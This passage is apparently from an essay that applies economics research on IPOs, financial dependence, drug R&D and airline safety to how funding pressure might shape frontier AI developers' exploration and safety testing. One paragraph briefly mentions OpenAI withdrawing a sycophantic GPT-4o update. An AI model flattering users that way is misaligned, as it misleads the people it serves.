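Going public gives a company money and new shareholders to satisfy. In *Does Going Public Affect Innovation?*, Shai Bernstein (2015) compared American companies that went public with others that applied to do so and then withdrew. The companies that went public might have been better to begin with, so he used changes in the Nasdaq index in the two months after each application, because a falling market leads some companies to withdraw for reasons unrelated to their research.

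Bernstein found that companies that listed produced about as many patents as they would have if they had stayed private, but those patents received about 40 per cent fewer citations each. Skilled inventors left, and those who stayed did less influential work. The companies made up for some of this by buying other firms and hiring new inventors. The result applies best to companies whose decision to list depended on the stock market, and citations are an imperfect measure of a patent's worth.

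Viral Acharya and Zhaoxia Xu (2017) found more encouraging results in *Financial Dependence and Innovation*. In industries that need a lot of outside money, listed companies produced more patents than similar private companies, and their patents were better and more novel. In industries that can pay for their own research, listed companies had no clear advantage. The comparison is less like an experiment than Bernstein's, but frontier AI needs more outside money than almost any other industry. Anthropic's public offering could therefore help its research by paying for computing power, even if some of its best researchers became rich and left.

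### Which results apply to frontier developers?

According to Hill and Stein, people in another field would rush their work as structural biologists do only if they agree on which projects are valuable, losing leaves them clearly worse off, and extra time reliably improves the work. Frontier AI meets the first two conditions, since the leading developers are building similar coding agents and can lose customers within weeks. It meets the third only partly, because extra weeks help developers test a model and correct its behaviour but can't fix a pretraining run that has failed to produce a better model.

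A rushed AI model is much easier to correct than a rushed protein structure. OpenAI began to withdraw its sycophantic GPT-4o update three days after finishing its release, whereas biologists waited years for a better structure. But a poor structure mostly wastes other scientists' time, while a faulty model can harm millions of users before anyone corrects it. A developer also cannot withdraw an open-weights model once people have downloaded it. Quick correction therefore limits the harm from ordinary mistakes in AI but does little about the most serious ones.

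The drug study's findings apply fairly well to a developer such as OpenAI. Both industries do expensive research with uncertain results, and outsiders find it hard to judge how good a project is. The main difference is that a drug takes about ten years to reach the market, while an AI researcher can test many ideas in a month. A drug company therefore needs years of secure funding before it will risk starting something new, but an AI developer could keep up a good deal of inexpensive exploration with funding for only a short time. The projects most at risk are those that need a large share of its chips.

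Even a rich developer may explore too little, because rivals often get the benefit. In *Evaluation and Learning in R&D Investment*, Frankel, Krieger and colleagues (2025) found that novel drug candidates inspire more successful drugs later, though they are harder to evaluate than incremental ones. In AI, for example, Google's researchers invented the transformer, which OpenAI used to build ChatGPT.

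The evidence suggests that waste depends on who supervises managers. Mark Zuckerberg controls most of Meta's votes, and Anthropic's public shareholders also have little power over its managers. *More Cash, Less Innovation* would predict little trouble at frontier developers if competition were all that mattered, since few industries are more competitive. But in its costly and confused search for a strategy in 2025, Meta looked more like the multinationals with weak oversight than like the drug companies.

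The comparison with airlines is the least certain. Regulators set minimum standards for maintenance, and independent investigators examine every serious crash, so an airline short of money can cut only the care that the rules don't require. AI developers decide far more of their own testing, so one that is short of money has more it can cut. A crash hurts an airline at once, though, and a developer that depends on investors' trust may have similarly good reason to avoid a visible accident.

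### Does one pattern fit?

The evidence is strongest that scarcity makes organisations less willing to explore. Drug companies explored more when they expected a windfall, while junk-bond issuers and companies caught by the 2008 crisis shifted away from exploratory work when money became tighter. The theory of threat rigidity predicts the same narrowing. There is weaker support for the claims that scarcity makes organisations more efficient at familiar work and less willing to take care.

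The gain in efficiency comes partly from giving up unfamiliar projects. These fail more often, so a company that drops them will usually get more patents per dollar for a few years. Whether it has done well depends on what those projects would have led to, which patent counts measure poorly. DeepSeek's work on memory and communication between chips is a better example of real efficiency, but a shortage of chips caused it, and DeepSeek had enough money to be patient.

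The companies Bernstein studied don't fit the pattern, because they gained money and their inventions became less influential. The multinationals in *More Cash, Less Innovation* don't fit a simple version of it either, since their exploration made their patents less valuable. The effect of money seems to depend on the conditions that come with it. The Hughes institute gave scientists both money and patience, while a stock market listing brings money along with shareholders who watch each quarter's results.

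The evidence on how financial pressure affects care is weakest for the safety work that matters most. Workers' injuries are good evidence that losing cash can make a company less safe, but employers already knew how to prevent most of those injuries. A frontier developer often doesn't know which test would reveal a dangerous fault, so its safety work is a kind of exploration. The drug study may therefore be a better guide to AI safety than the airline evidence. If it is, a developer worried about its next funding round would keep running its standard tests and put off the research needed to design better ones.
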